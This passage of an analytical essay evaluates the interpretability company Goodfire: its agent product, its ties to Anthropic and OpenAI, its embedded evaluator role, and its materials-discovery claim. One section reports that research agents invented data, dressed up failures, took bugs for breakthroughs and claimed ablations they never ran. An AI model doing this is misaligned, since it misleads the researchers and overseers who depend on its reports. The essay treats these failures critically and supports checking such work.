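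Goodfire charges individuals $1,000 a month, and half that for the first two months. The subscription includes credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 each at full price. Users can exchange credits for GPU time, or use their own cluster and pay nothing for computing. Goodfire also offers grants aimed at life scientists and AI safety researchers. Its contracts with large companies reach seven figures.

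### Cheap controls and cheap second tries

There is little excuse for leaving out a control when an agent can shuffle a decoder, repeat a benchmark with new seeds or train a probe on the plain activations with almost no human effort. An agent can also try to prove a label wrong. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes competing explanations for a unit and tests them with prompts written for the purpose.

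The same low cost makes it easy to try many analyses and keep the best. Suppose an agent runs 20 independent analyses on data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant. The chance that at least one does is:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If an agent runs 40 independent analyses, about a month's allowance on Silico, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 87 percent. A summary of only the analysis that worked would look the same as a summary of a single planned test. The customer should ask how many analyses the agent ran, including the abandoned ones. The best protection is to withhold some data from the agent until it has committed to one analysis, then run that analysis once on the withheld data.

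Goodfire recommends running several agents on the same open question. It considers the effort worthwhile if one agent finds something useful, and it counts the result as replication if they all reach the same conclusion. The replication claim is only partly right, because agents that share a language model, a dataset and an SAE can make the same mistake. Agreement would be stronger evidence if each agent had different data or a separately trained SAE. If only one agent in ten finds an effect, that effect is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

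### Errors that research agents make

Goodfire says its own agents tend to be too optimistic. Some invented data; an agent that couldn't download a dataset, for example, might draw the trend it expected to find. Others made failures look better than they were, perhaps by featuring the one input in 100 that worked. They also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, accepting 100 percent accuracy without questioning it.

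A reader can't interpret an F1 score without knowing how common the concept was in the test. Goodfire gives the example of an agent that called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, that is worse than the 0.67 a detector would score by always answering "yes". For a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, 0.5 could be quite good.

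Goodfire's remedy is a second agent that reviews the first one's work, either afterwards or while it runs. GPT-5 once found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. But reviewing agents make mistakes too. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by Chenhao Tan, describes a system that checks whether automated research followed its plan, whether its experiments can be rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The failures Tan found include agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when the code showed they had not. A customer should therefore ask for the code and have a person rerun the main result from the raw data.

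The models in these examples are now old, and Goodfire expected many of the errors to fade as models improved. Before trusting the current agent on a real problem, a customer can test it on one model with a planted behaviour and another with nothing planted. Human checking was the main bottleneck in Goodfire's work, and the bottleneck gets worse as experiments become easier to run.

### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

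Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, and Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, advises Goodfire. Silico's agent runs only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties make some of the evidence less independent. For example, Shone and Dunlap's experiments support Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable, but they were done at Anthropic, which is an investor in his employer.

OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable another way.

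On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use their platform on the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The published plans for three of the groups differ a good deal:

| Group | What it will publish | Stated limits |
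|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | "Learnings and findings" as the work progresses | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Apollo Research | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | A final report, including which requests for access OpenAI refused | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |

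Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that Transluce is taking no payment, and that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. In describing Goodfire's part, OpenAI promises no particular report and mentions no outside reader for the full results. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent audit.

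Outside researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model that OpenAI hasn't released. They could try the same method on an open model, but that would test only the method, not the finding. The fourth group, METR, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If Goodfire studied that run too, METR's results could serve as a partial check on Goodfire's.

Even the groups with firmer terms have limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo might be unable to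 reach a definite answer because OpenAI had narrowed its pilot.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, had proposed a stricter standard. It would bar frontier AI companies from owning, governing or having other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them. It is debatable whether Anthropic's stake counts as ownership under this standard, but a company that depends on both labs' models and has discussed a sale to one of them would have trouble meeting it. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, so it has interested parties as well.

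Conflicts of interest matter least when anyone can repeat the work. Anyone can repeat Goodfire's measurements on open Qwen models, and inneratom-ai has already repeated and extended one of them.

### About 30 percent more candidate materials

Goodfire's home page lists a result of "~30% more viable candidate materials with target properties". The details are in *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* (2026), which Goodfire wrote with staff from its partner Radical AI, a materials company.

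The model is MatterGen, a diffusion model that removes noise in steps, like SDXL-Turbo, but produces crystals instead of images. The team wanted materials with a band gap of 4 to 6 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy an electron needs to carry current, and it largely determines what a semiconductor can be used for. Only 15 percent of samples from a version of MatterGen fine-tuned to target a requested band gap fell in this range. Only 6.5 percent were also stable, different from the others in the batch, and absent from the training data, which is what "viable" means here.

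Goodfire used a probe rather than an SAE, training it to predict the finished material's band gap from MatterGen's activations partway through generation. After each proposed step, the software checks the prediction. It accepts the step if the predicted band gap has improved. Otherwise, it usually accepts small setbacks and rejects most large ones.

Of the four claims, this experiment mostly supports detection. The probe's readings must carry some information about the eventual band gap for the search to be better targeted, though Goodfire doesn't report the probe's accuracy. The experiment doesn't test influence in the usual sense, because the software chooses between steps and never changes a unit inside the model. It also doesn't show how MatterGen computes with that information or what the probe misses. The headline makes a fifth kind of claim, that the reading is useful, and a customer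 may reasonably care about that most.

A 30 percent relative gain on a 6.5 percent baseline gives about 8.5 percent, or two more candidates per 100 samples. Goodfire gives no sample size or error bars, which matter a great deal for a difference this small. With 1,000 samples from each method, the expected counts would be 65 and 85, and the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from −0.3 to 4.3 percentage points, so the gain could be luck. With 10,000 samples from each, the interval would be 1.3 to 2.7 points, which would be convincing. Goodfire also reports the gain as both 27 and 30 percent, and the baseline as 6.5 percent in the text but about 10 percent in a caption. These figures may come from different settings, but a reader can't tell whether they do.

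Goodfire compared the search with fine-tuned MatterGen at different settings for how strongly MatterGen steers its output toward the requested band gap. This was important because a badly chosen setting would have made the baseline look weak. The search did better at every strength tested, both at hitting the range and at producing viable materials.

Goodfire's report doesn't compare its method with two simpler ones. One is an ordinary property predictor that takes the partly generated material as input instead of the model's activations. Goodfire cites earlier work in which exact outside measurements successfully guided a diffusion model, so this is an obvious baseline. If it did as well, the gain would come from the search rather than from interpretability.

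A customer could also generate more materials and discard the failures. At the baseline rate, 1,300 samples would yield as many viable candidates as 1,000 samples with the search, as long as the extra ones weren't duplicates. Goodfire used the same sampling settings for both methods but doesn't report how long each took. If checking and rejecting steps adds more than 30 percent to the time per sample, the customer might do better by generating the extra samples. A third run, with the probe's predictions shuffled, would show whether the probe's readings improve the results or the extra sampling steps help by themselves.

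Nobody has reported making any of these materials. Goodfire used approximate calculations of their properties. If the probe learned from the same approximations, the search may favour materials for which those calculations are wrong. Radical AI is building robotic laboratories, so it is well placed to make the materials and test them. On the published evidence, the method looks promising and the gain plausible, but that evidence doesn't prove that interpretability produced the gain.

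### Results in a single sentence

Other results come with much less detail. Goodfire says on its home page that it traced a robot's unstable behaviour to "brittle internal features". This is a claim about mechanism, but the entry doesn't identify the robot or the features, give any measurements, or say whether changing the features made the robot stable. In another entry, Goodfire says it found which features of a heart-ultrasound model "encoded real clinical understanding". To support that, a report would need to rule out simpler explanations, such as the features responding to the type of scanner.

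Balsam's example of a drink-driving question is more specific. Models that Transluce had tested would say that someone who has had four drinks should drive home if everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher found a neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, and the show notes say that turning it up corrected the answer "with no off-target effects". The correction is evidence that the neuron influences the answer, but the claim of no side effects is much broader, and its value depends on which other prompts the researcher tried. A first check could be whether turning up the neuron changes answers to questions about four cups of coffee.

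### What a sound report contains

Whoever produced the finding, a reader should be able to locate each of these in the report or get it on request:

- The unit and layer, with the exact version of the model and of any SAE or probe.
- The data used to find the unit, the data used to test it, and the number of analyses tried.
- A score for the label on new text that includes near misses, next to the score of a rule that ignores the label.
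- The intervention, its strength, the result predicted in advance, and the effect on unrelated tasks.
- A random control, such as an equally strong push along a random direction or a probe trained on shuffled labels.
- The best simple baseline, such as a prompt, an ordinary probe or more samples, given the same data and computing budget.
- A replication on held-out data, preferably with a new training seed and by someone with no stake in the result.
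- The unexplained remainder, including reconstruction error, failed cases, and the layers and inputs nobody examined.
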